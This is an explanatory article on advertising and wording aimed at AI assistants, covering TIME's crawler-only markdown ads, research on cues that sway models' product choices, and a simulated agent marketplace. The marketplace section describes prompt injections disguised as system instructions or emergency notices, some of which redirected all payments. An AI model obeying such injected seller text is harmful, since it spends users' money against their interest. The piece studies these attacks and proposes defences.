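Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's content, blocked the advertisements within two weeks of the first report about them. Jesse Dwyer, its head of communications, said the company works constantly to guard users against deception. Dwyer warned that publishers using "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" risk a lower trust score in Perplexity's search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*. Perplexity did not answer when Digiday asked what it meant by deceptive or how the block worked.

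TIME stood by its approach. Howard told The Media Copilot that TIME had met with Perplexity and compared the markdown page with the ordinary page. He called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information, and said Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down. Goodhart argued that models can evaluate the facts and use or ignore them, and that users get worse answers when models are wrong about brands.

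AI companies can have reasons to dislike paid messages whether or not the messages are deceptive. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* reports that Perplexity had already dropped the advertising it began testing in 2024, out of concern that even labelled placements would undermine trust. Shiv Gupta, who runs a training company for the advertising industry, told Digiday that other AI companies may block such advertisements too, partly to keep control of how their products make money.

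Critics also call it cloaking, which is showing a search engine's crawler something different from what people see at the same address. Google treats cloaking as spam because it lets a site rank for content that visitors won't find there. TIME's pages fit the basic description, and Lane considers them a textbook case. A change of format alone would be harmless. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, offers a tool that converts pages to markdown (*Markdown for Agents*), and a faithful conversion gives the machine the same article in fewer characters. But TIME's version adds material that isn't on the page people see.

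TIME tells the crawler that the material is an advertisement, which makes this less deceptive than ordinary cloaking. Ordinary web pages also carry advertising that a crawler has to separate from the article, often with less clear labels. But the user has no easy way to see what TIME showed the assistant. Lane found no link from the human page to the markdown one, and had to pose as a crawler to read it. TIME's published list of permitted AI companies also leaves out Anthropic, although TIME sends Anthropic's crawlers both the pages and the advertisements. Letting anyone open the machine version at a public address would resolve most of the cloaking complaint.

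### When the label gets lost

Labelling an advertisement for the crawler helps the user only if the label stays with the claim. AI search systems often cut a page into short passages, store them separately and retrieve whichever ones seem relevant. If a system cuts the Project Management Institute's advertisement, which is about 20,000 characters long, into passages of 2,000 characters, only the first of the ten includes the label from the top of the page. The other nine can reach the model as text from time.com, and an answer can repeat the claim about 16 per cent higher pay as if TIME had reported it.

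AI answers already omit nearly all the commercial disclosures on the ordinary web pages they cite, according to a study cited by Pachal. About a quarter of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews carried a disclosure, and 86 per cent of answers cited at least one such page. Pachal doubts that including the disclosures would help much, because nearly every shopping answer would then have a label. People who ask an AI for advice need it to act in their interest and take account of who paid for each source.

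Oasy, an Amsterdam startup, detects AI bots on a publisher's site and shows them a sponsored snippet that human readers don't see. Each snippet is meant to be short enough to stay in the same passage as its disclosure label, so that a system can't take in one without the other. Publishers get the tool free, and advertisers pay per thousand bot views. Choy Travers, Oasy's co-founder, says in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) that AI companies are responsible if they strip the label afterwards. He also concedes that measurement is weak, and compares the product to a motorway billboard. The Media Copilot runs Oasy on its own site, so it has a stake in the idea.

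The market has kept growing since the dispute. By late October, TIME had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers were launching campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report by The Information. *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026) reports that the Daily Mail was running about a dozen tests with brands before launching its own AI visibility product next year.

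### Why would a model keep the advertisement?

In an interview for The Media Copilot, Pachal asked Howard why a model that can cleanly separate the advertisement from the article wouldn't just discard the advertisement.

An assistant should ignore most of Ally's text but keep the claim about early direct deposit as a lead. If its user wants that feature, the assistant can confirm it in Ally's terms, then look for other banks that offer it. The user loses nothing, and Ally gets onto the list of banks the assistant considers. Likewise, if a newspaper bought the space to promote its investigation of water bills, the assistant could open the price table and ignore the praise around it.

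But Ally can publish the same facts on its own website for much less. By Mobian's count, about 15 per cent of brands already have their own markdown pages. TIME adds its reputation, which Howard used to sell the earlier service: "We can help you because of the domain authority of Time." TIME earned that reputation with its journalism, but the advertisement comes from the bank's brief. An assistant that keeps track of who wrote what would attribute the claims to Ally and give them about as much weight as Ally's website. TIME would presumably turn away an obvious fraud, so its acceptance of an advertiser is some evidence that the advertiser is legitimate, but that adds little for a well-known bank. The premium price therefore makes most sense if models sometimes fail to distinguish an advertiser's claims from TIME's journalism.

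TIME marks where its advertisements begin and end, so an AI company can easily remove them. A promotional article written to read like journalism is much harder to filter out. If Perplexity lowers a publisher's trust score for labelled advertisements but fails to catch disguised ones, publishers will learn to disguise them. An AI company can avoid this by removing labelled advertisements without penalising the publisher, and lowering trust scores only for publishers that hide who paid.

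## Wording and cues that change what a machine picks

An AI company can remove TIME's labelled advertisements but not titles or descriptions, because the assistant can't choose without them. A publisher can therefore try to influence the assistant through how it words them, without exchanging any messages with it. Most experiments on such wording involve headphones, cameras and coffee machines, and they find that a sentence can be worth anything from almost nothing to a lot of money to a seller.

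### From fake ratings to edited titles

Older recommender systems learned mostly from users' ratings, so sellers who wanted to cheat created fake accounts. In a shilling attack, these accounts give one item high ratings and rate other items normally to blend in, and the system trained on those ratings recommends the item more often. When AI search engines arrived, attention moved to the text of web pages. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in a 2024 paper that tested which edits make a page more visible in AI answers.

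In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared shilling attacks, which use fake ratings, with edits to product titles. Their main target was Recformer, a recommender that uses a language model to read product titles. They measured exposure, the share of users who have an item among their top 50 recommendations. For sports products, exposure started at 0.29 per cent. Four kinds of shilling attack left it between 0.28 and 0.30 per cent, while editing the titles raised it to 1.07 per cent.

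Adding words like "amazing" and "perfect" to product titles lowered exposure by about 15 per cent in two product categories and made no difference in a third. Using ChatGPT to make titles more attractive raised exposure by between 4 and 27 per cent. Much larger gains, up to 520 per cent, came from a program that replaced words with near-synonyms, checked the recommender's new score and kept the changes that helped. It used about 90 queries per title and changed three or four words.

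Overall accuracy hardly changed. The usual measure, NDCG@10, is higher when the items users went on to choose appear near the top of a list of ten. For sports products, it was 0.0078 both before and after the most effective edits.

An operator that watched only this score would miss the attack, because most of the recommendations were already wrong. In the comparison with fake ratings, the top ten contained about 2.8 per cent of the items that users went on to choose. An attack can therefore swap many wrong recommendations for other wrong ones without changing the score. Zhang and colleagues picked a random tenth of the products to promote, which would normally fill about five of every 50 places. Their best edits for sports products raised exposure by 448 per cent, enough to fill about 27. An operator that tracked how often each item appears would notice that increase immediately.

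*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that still uses fake users. The attack rewrites an item's title and plants invented user histories in which the item appears next to popular items.

### What one sentence is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a user could lose because of a product's wording. Exposure shows that wording matters but doesn't measure this loss. They showed a language model two product cards, each with a name, price, star rating, number of ratings and plain description, and asked it to recommend "Left" or "Right" to a customer. The products had the same specifications, rating and starting price, but the seller of one could add a sentence to its description.

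The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the cue's price-equivalent. Each cue appeared equally often on the left and right, and equally often on each product in a pair. The main experiment had 113,472 trials with seven models, using six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines.

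When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It chose headphones with the sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" 99 per cent of the time. Although the two sentences were about equally persuasive at equal prices, the serial number sentence stopped working at a 2 per cent premium, while the best-seller claim kept working until the premium reached 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

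The effects of other popularity claims varied widely. "A popular choice" was worth 0.7 per cent and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" 1.3 per cent, but a claim to be the number one model with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4 per cent. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 per cent on headphones but only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, where a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6 per cent. The relevance of the experts therefore affected GPT-4o's choices, though it could not verify that they existed.

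The most troubling result is that framing changed how GPT-4o valued a product. It accepted a premium of 22.3 per cent for a card that said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one that said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both state the same fact. Changing "25%" to "1 in 4", or a rating of 4.8 out of 5 to 9.6 out of 10, made no difference. An assistant with this weakness would fail the earlier test of restating a claim the other way round.

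### From a choice to a price

Economists usually explain such choices with random utility. An option's value to the chooser has a systematic part, which depends on things like price, and a random part, which accounts for inconsistent choices, as Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, set out. With a common assumption about the random part, the chance of choosing the product with the cue is

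P = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − s × g))

where c is the pull of the cue, g is the price premium in per cent and s is the model's sensitivity to price. P is one half when c = s × g, so the price-equivalent is c divided by s.

Suppose a cue's pull, c, is 3 and the model's price sensitivity, s, is 0.25. The model chooses the product 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, and the price-equivalent is 12 per cent. A second cue with twice the pull raises the choice rate only to 99.8 per cent but doubles the price-equivalent to 24 per cent. Choice rates therefore can't separate strong cues. With the first cue, a model four times as sensitive to price still chooses the product 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price-equivalent is only 3 per cent.

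The formula treats price sensitivity as fixed, but GPT-4o's sensitivity changed with the cue. It was about 1.1 per percentage point with no cue, 0.3 with the best-seller claim and 0.1 with the keep-or-return framing. So a strong cue seems to weaken the effect of price on the model's choices as well as make the product more appealing. Instead of using the formula for their main results, Buecheler and colleagues therefore drew straight lines between the measured choice rates and found where the line crossed one half.

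Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, estimate how large a price cut, how much better a rating or how many more reviews would have the same effect as an expert endorsement. But they tested endorsements and prices in separate experiments, so no model had to weigh one against the other.

### The same sentence, different models

The table gives the price-equivalents for headphones, in per cent. The last column is the share of trials in which the model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10 per cent and neither had a cue. Jev, a model built to make decisions, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

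| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | Number one, 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Few left in stock | 9 in 10 keep it | Chose the dearer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 | 18% |
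| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | 44% |
| Jev | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, appears very easy to sway, but price has little effect on its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much more sensitive to price. At equal prices, it chose the product with the expert endorsement 75 per cent of the time, but a small premium was enough to change its choice. It also avoided products that were nearly out of stock.

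Because the models differ so much, a seller would want to test its wording on each of them. When Buecheler and colleagues tried nine cues on GPT-4o and kept the best one for each product, the effect of that cue was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. They also found no sign that cues cancel each other out when a seller combines several, although that test was too small to rule out moderate interactions.

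The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. Rephrasing the question to GPT-4o changed the value of strong cues by up to about 8 points. The best-seller claim was worth 10 per cent on one pair of headphones and more than 26 on another. Sending Jev the same cards in a different data format raised the claim's value from 2.0 to 10.8 per cent. Each condition had only six pairs of products, and a single sentence represented scarcity. Most of the tests ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The models also had to answer with one word, without looking anything up. An assistant that can check a shop's sales figures has less reason to trust a sentence about them.

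### Agents in a shop and products in a list

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents a more realistic task. Each agent had two product pages open in a test online shop and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers' software, ABxLab, changed the pages before the agent saw them. It could add a nudge (a cue that steers a choice without removing any options), such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and gave the same kind of choice to 30 people.

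GPT-5 was 62 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had a higher rating, 25 points if it had a lower price and 13 points if it came with a nudge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47, 33 and 37. For people, they were 5, 9 and 10, and only the effect of the nudges was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first, and hardly reacted to anything else.

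Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased. That is fair for order and for some of the nudges, but a strong reaction to ratings and prices isn't a bias in itself. If the user hasn't stated a preference and two products look alike, taking the cheaper or better-rated one is sensible. It is more concerning that the size of the difference mattered so little. When the researchers varied the gaps, even a doubled price had only a modest effect, so agents seem to respond to which product is ahead but respond little to how far ahead it is.

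The user's stated preferences greatly changed how the agents responded to expert endorsements. Endorsements had almost no effect when the agents learned that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts". When they learned that the user highly values such recommendations, the agents followed the endorsements nearly every time, regardless of price and rating.

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, tested lists instead of pairs. They asked models for suggestions from ten invented products and changed one product's description at a time to appeal to a known human bias. With claims of popularity written by marketing experts, models suggested coffee machines more often, by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points depending on the model. These averages include only the products with a statistically significant change (six to ten of the ten), so the effect across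 all products is somewhat smaller.

They also compared a real price cut with an advertised discount that left the price unchanged. For Llama 70B, halving a coffee machine's price without mentioning the cut raised the recommendation rate by 11 points on average, with a significant effect on four products. Advertising a discount, typically of about a quarter, raised it by 23 points, with a significant effect on nine.

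Telling the models to consider only product features and the user's request didn't help, and neither did letting Claude 3.7 reason before it answered. The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings, which are several times longer and already full of sales talk, but a claim of popularity still raised the recommendation rates of three laptops, from 12 to 30 per cent, 2 to 13 per cent and 12 to 32 per cent.

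Scarcity cues had different effects across experiments. They made products less popular with most models in *Bias Beware* and had almost no effect in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. In ABxLab, every nudge, including the two about scarcity, had a significant effect on average once the products had equal ratings and prices. Wording may explain some of the difference, since "Only a few left in stock" describes the supply while "available only for the next hour—Buy now!" sets a deadline. A publisher can't assume that wording that works on readers will also work on their assistants.

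### Which cues deserve any weight

An item's place in a list affects whether a machine picks it, even when the order is arbitrary, but the direction of the effect varies. GPT-4o leaned towards the first of Buecheler and colleagues' two cards, but towards the second of the two pages in ABxLab, by 40 points when ratings and prices were equal. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) found that a related bias towards the first offer to arrive gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality in a simulated market. An assistant can guard against order effects by making each choice twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treating the two items as tied if the answers differ.

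Some of these effects don't harm the user. When two products are identical, the assistant has to pick one somehow, and a printed serial number is as good a reason as any. GPT-4o stopped choosing by serial number once that meant paying 2 per cent more. Nudges moved GPT-5's choices by 53 points when ratings and prices were equal but by only 13 when they weren't, so most of their effect was on choices that mattered little. The user loses when a cue outweighs a real difference between products, and the cue's price-equivalent measures how large a difference it can outweigh. A seller that keeps losing ties to a rival has reason to complain whether or not the user is harmed.

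An assistant that ignored ratings, sales figures and endorsements would choose worse, because they carry information. In ABxLab the strongest nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known product-review site. That claim is good evidence if true, and the assistant can check it by visiting the site. "Recommended by audio experts" doesn't identify the experts, and the seller of a bad pair of headphones could write it as easily as the seller of a good pair. Its likelihood ratio, by the standard of the worked example, is close to 1, yet GPT-4o would let the user pay 19.8 per cent more for a product described this way. Even a genuine rating is weaker evidence if the seller chose which reviews to show.

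*A Cue's Hidden Price* can't separate a reasonable response from a mistaken one in these cases because, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, the price-equivalent of an endorsement includes both. The keep-or-return framing is easier to interpret. Both cards give the same information, so the whole 22.3 per cent comes from the wording.

### Headlines, summaries and the name of the publisher

Filandrianos and colleagues included books among the products in *Bias Beware* and report similar results for them. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models for News Recommendation*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predicted that models would favour news articles whose headlines and summaries were framed in a particular way, but they ran no experiment.

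Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, ran an experiment on news that varied the publisher's name but not the headline. They took 3,855 news events from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story, and had models choose one of three articles on each event. Showing the publishers' names changed which articles the models chose, and so did swapping the names between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and were more likely to pick a right-leaning article when it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

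They also found that models often judged a source's prestige differently depending on whether it was described as a certain number of years old or as established in a certain year, although the two descriptions meant the same thing. Any newspaper could use this framing effect.

Newer models still have such preferences. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on real searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Models chose a paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it carried the name and address of a source they favoured than when the same paper carried those of a source they disliked. Across the three kinds of search, the researchers also looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of them. Models chose the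 worse item 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disliked source, and 2 per cent of the time when the sources were reversed.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding a famous affiliation, such as Google DeepMind or MIT, made models worse at judging the quality of academic papers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 32.5 per cent.

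An assistant shouldn't simply hide publishers' names, because a newspaper's record is evidence about its next article. The 0.3 in the worked example came from such a record. But a model can also pick up in training a vague sense that a newspaper is respectable, which is different from a record of what it got right. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from two invented shops, one of which had the better product 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time even when the two products were equally good. An assistant that learns from a user's past clicks could come to favour a newspaper in the same way, and keep favouring it after it got worse.

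Models also relied more on the source when a listing left something out. If a product had no price, for instance, they assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products made five models choose the favoured shop 3 to 28 points less often. So a local newspaper that an assistant has little information about should gain from plainly stating each article's publication date, length and source documents.

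Claims of popularity and expert approval seem the most likely to work for articles, as they do for headphones, because they don't depend on what the product is. A "most read" label is close to "A popular choice", which had little effect, but "the most-read investigation of the year, with 100,000 readers" might do much better. Positive framing should carry over for the same reason. The false notice that an article goes behind a paywall at midnight seems less likely to work, because scarcity did badly in two of the three experiments.

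Cues may sway an assistant's choice of news articles even more easily than its choice of headphones. Dozens of outlets cover the same event with nearly the same facts, and cues have the strongest effects when the options are alike. Most articles also have no price to weigh against a cue. But an assistant that reads all 3,000 words of an investigation has much more information to weigh against one added sentence, and cues had weaker effects in *Bias Beware* when the Amazon listings were long. The risk is greatest when the assistant chooses from headlines and summaries alone, which it may do to save money.

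A test on news could use reading time instead of price. An operator could give its assistant two summaries of equally good articles, add "most read" to one, and raise that article's stated reading time until the assistant chose it only half the time. If that took four extra minutes, the label could add up to four minutes of reading whenever it changed the assistant's choice.

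## Magentic Marketplace: assistants facing hundreds of sellers' agents

In the experiments on wording, the seller only added a sentence to a page. A seller's agent can also answer the assistant's questions and make it an offer, all within seconds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Microsoft Research and Arizona State University, simulates a market in which customers' assistants deal with hundreds of such agents. The sellers offer Mexican food and contractors' services, so the results are only indirect evidence about articles and videos.

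### How the market works

The larger version has 100 assistants, each shopping for one customer, and 300 business agents. The software allows five actions. Assistants can search for businesses and pay them, business agents can send proposals that list items and prices, and both sides can send and fetch messages. A business agent can't search for customers, so it must wait for an assistant to write first.

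One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant knows this request and the dish's average price, but not which restaurants have live music or what each one charges. The restaurants don't know the customer's budget.

For each purchase, the researchers calculate the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a satisfactory meal is worth $22. A restaurant with both amenities that charges $12 gives a utility of 10, and one that charges $10 gives 12. A restaurant that charges $9 but has no live music gives −9, which is worse than buying nothing.

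Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. It is highest when each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the study, gives this maximum as about 2,200 for the restaurants, or $22 per customer. The score excludes the sellers' profits and the cost of sending messages. It also doesn't measure quality beyond whether a purchase meets the customer's requirements, so a superb meal and a mediocre one count the same.

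### Good search and ordinary search

The researchers tried two kinds of search. With perfect search, the assistant starts with the three businesses that best match its request and only has to ask for details and choose. With the more realistic kind, it writes its own queries and gets pages of ten businesses whose menus match them.

GPT-4.1 came very close to the best possible score with perfect search. It isn't clear which other models did, because Bansal and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's post lists GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet. With realistic search, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still beat a simple rule that always bought from the cheapest business with the right menu, without knowing its amenities.

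That rule was given every price, so the assistants' conversations with sellers must have helped. An assistant that ignored every message could not have found out who had live music. But the sellers' messages were mostly answers to the assistant's own questions, which left the sellers' agents less freedom to choose the subject than they would have in an unprompted pitch.

### More sellers, worse choices

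Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of realistic search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model in the table, which gives approximate figures for the restaurants.

| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
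| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10 to 15 |

The text of Microsoft's post gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but the post's chart and the 44 per cent fall that Bansal and colleagues report both suggest about 1,100.

More options shouldn't hurt a careful chooser, who could read the first three results and ignore the other 97. The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini wrote to nearly every business and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that so many conversations fill the model's context (the text it works from) with poor matches and make a poor proposal more likely to arrive early.

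The length of the text probably isn't the main cause. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models, most of them small and open, questions with one right answer and between 5 and 160 options. Accuracy fell as the list grew. When they kept the options the same and added thousands of words of irrelevant text, accuracy didn't fall in the same way. With long lists, the models became less confident in the right answer, and later options were less likely to displace an early favourite. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, but it still fell as the list grew.

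Comparing the options in small groups and then comparing the winners also raised a small Llama model's accuracy, by about 20 percentage points at 160 options. Asking the question several times with the options in different orders and combining the answers raised it by about the same amount. An assistant choosing six of forty articles could divide them at random into eight groups of five, keep the best two from each, and pick six from those sixteen. This takes more computing than a single pass, so an operator has some reason to skip it.

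### Why the first proposal wins

Once an assistant had written to several businesses, it usually accepted whichever proposal arrived first. In Microsoft's published results, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 per cent and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b 80 per cent. GPT-4.1 did so least often, at 60 per cent when choosing among contractors.

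Bansal and colleagues derive the 10- to 30-fold advantage of speed over quality, mentioned earlier, from these results. The ratio only compares how often the first and third proposals won: 14 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (93.3 to 6.7) and 4.5 to 1 for GPT-4.1 among the contractors. It doesn't measure how much better the third proposal would have to be to win.

All these percentages are multiples of 1/15, so each may come from as few as fifteen purchases. If so, moving one of Claude's purchases from the first seller to the third would cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5. The direction of the bias is much more certain than its size, because every model that could reliably complete purchases was biased in the same direction.

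When the first proposal arrives, the assistant can compare it only with buying nothing. A satisfactory meal is worth twice the average price, so almost any proposal that fits the request looks good. If the assistant pays at once, later sellers can't win the sale by cutting their prices.

A publisher's agent would also benefit from answering first. Suppose the resident with the water bills asks for something to read at lunch, and the assistant writes to forty publishers' agents. An agent that sends everyone the same stock pitch can answer in under a second, so it beats one that first checks whether its publisher's investigation covers the resident's district, even though the slower answer is more useful.

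If the articles on offer are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the resident, and reply speed is unrelated to quality, the first reply is worth 5 on average, however many agents the assistant writes to. The best of three replies is worth 7.5 on average, and the best of forty is worth 9.8. In practice the first reply may well be worse than average, because publishers that expect assistants to take the first reply will spend their money on speed.

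Response speed matters less in a morning briefing, since all forty items are there before the assistant starts choosing. For live requests, the assistant can collect replies for ten seconds and then read them in random order, so an agent that answers in one second has no advantage over one that takes nine.

Such a rule should help because these models are better at comparing options than at waiting for them to arrive. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues put three identical businesses in different positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small Qwen3-4B strongly preferred one position, the third.

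### Fake awards, fake crowds and injected commands

In another experiment, one business put manipulative text in its description, and the researchers counted the payments it and its rivals received. The paper and the blog post both refer to six strategies, but one of the six listed in the paper is a control with an honest description.

Three of the other five are attempts at persuasion. The appeal to authority uses false awards and certificates, the appeal to social proof uses invented reviews and large, invented customer numbers, and the appeal to loss aversion uses warnings that eating elsewhere is dangerous. The last two are prompt injections. The basic one is disguised as a system instruction to choose this business. The strong one is disguised as an emergency notice and contains false accusations against rivals and an instruction to the assistant not to contact them.

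At most three payments were at stake in each run. The last column repeats the first-proposal results for comparison.

| Model | Payments after false awards, crowds or warnings | Payments after prompt injection | Took the first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no change | Almost no change | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Little change | Little change | 60% (contractors) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little change | Strong version cut rivals' payments to 1.6 of 3 | 87% |
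| GPT-4o | Accounts differ | All went to the manipulator | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | More went to the manipulator | All went to the manipulator | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | More went to the manipulator | All went to the manipulator | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge | None |

Qwen3-14B often stopped before paying or bought things indiscriminately, so its low payments to the manipulator aren't a sign of resistance. In the blog post, a caption lists GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, but the chart shows GPT-4o, so "GPT-4.1" is probably a mistake for GPT-4o.

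The strong models' resistance to false awards doesn't show that they can tell true awards from false ones, because every award in the test was false and the assistants had no way to check them. A model that ignores all awards would score as well as one that can tell which to believe, but it would do worse in a market where some awards are real. A better test would give some businesses true awards, let the assistant check them, and count the customers it gained by believing true awards as well as those it lost by believing false ones.

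### Bad judgement and obeying the wrong person

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely but still accepted the first proposal 93 per cent of the time. An assistant that pays too soon, or believes a seller's false claim to have many customers, has weighed the evidence badly. Obeying an injected command is a different problem, because the assistant has mistaken a seller's text for an instruction from someone with the right to give one.

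The operator can improve the assistant's judgement by forbidding payment until several proposals have arrived, shuffling them, and having the assistant check any claim that would change its choice. These measures don't stop the assistant from obeying a command it reads while comparing proposals.

The operator can defend against injection by keeping the seller's prose away from the model that chooses. A separate program could read each description and fill in a form with fixed fields for dishes, prices and amenities. A command to pick the restaurant would have no field to go in. But if the restaurant falsely claimed to have live music, the form would still include that claim. An injection could also manipulate the program that fills in the form, so that program shouldn't be able to make payments.

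The strong injection combines the two problems, because it contains both accusations and a command. An assistant that believed a rival had poisoned its customers would be right to avoid that rival, even without a command. Gemini resisted the vaguer warnings about rivals and the bare command, and gave in only when specific accusations and a command came together. This result doesn't show whether the accusations or the command made it give in, but repeating the test with the same accusations and no command would.

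### What has changed with newer models

The models in this market date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models have been tested in similar ways, but not in the same market.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each choice in both orders. Five small or older models picked whichever hotel came first in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves. Kireyev's standard is lenient, since a model passes even if it picks the first hotel 80 per cent of the time. The models also saw all the options at once, so the test can't show whether they would wait for a second proposal.

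In Microsoft's follow-up, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an assistant deals with a single seller whose opening offer is always too high. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95 per cent of these tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently but did little better, still getting poor deals in about 90 per cent of them.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with recent frontier models as buyers, though its sellers do something different from those in Magentic Marketplace. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose among ten real programs that fetch data from Amazon, and among ten that fetch it from Instagram. The researchers had already run every program on every question, so they knew which ones could answer. The buyers saw only short descriptions of the programs. Each seller's agent knew what its program really returned and could rewrite the description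 every round. Its only instruction was to get the program chosen more often.

Sellers on all five models tested began to overstate what their programs could do. With four of the models, buyers still found answers about as often as before, although the best program usually lost customers. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other's claims until their descriptions were nearly indistinguishable. The final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for any other seller model. Buyers resorted to choosing by list order, and their success rate dropped from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from picking at random. On Instagram it dropped from 77 to 40 per cent.

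So buyers much stronger than those of 2025 still chose by position once the descriptions no longer helped them tell the programs apart. It is hard to call this bad judgement. A claim that every seller makes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a perfect reasoner with only these descriptions would have to guess. To choose better, the buyers needed to try programs first or remember which ones had failed, and the experiment let them do neither.

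Summaries of articles could converge in the same way, with every newspaper's agent announcing original documents, if assistants choose without opening the articles.

### Reputation, repeat dealing and articles

Bansal and colleagues' market has no ratings, and its agents don't learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that answers quickly and lies about its live music loses no later business. A reader's assistant deals with the same newspapers every morning and could remember which ones wasted the reader's time, so a newspaper that lied could lose places in later briefings.

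Other simulations add some of this. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers see sellers' ratings and, in one version, warranties, but learn a product's true quality only after paying. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, with ratings, public profiles and a memory of past deals. They ran the market with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested five models in copies of it for another week.

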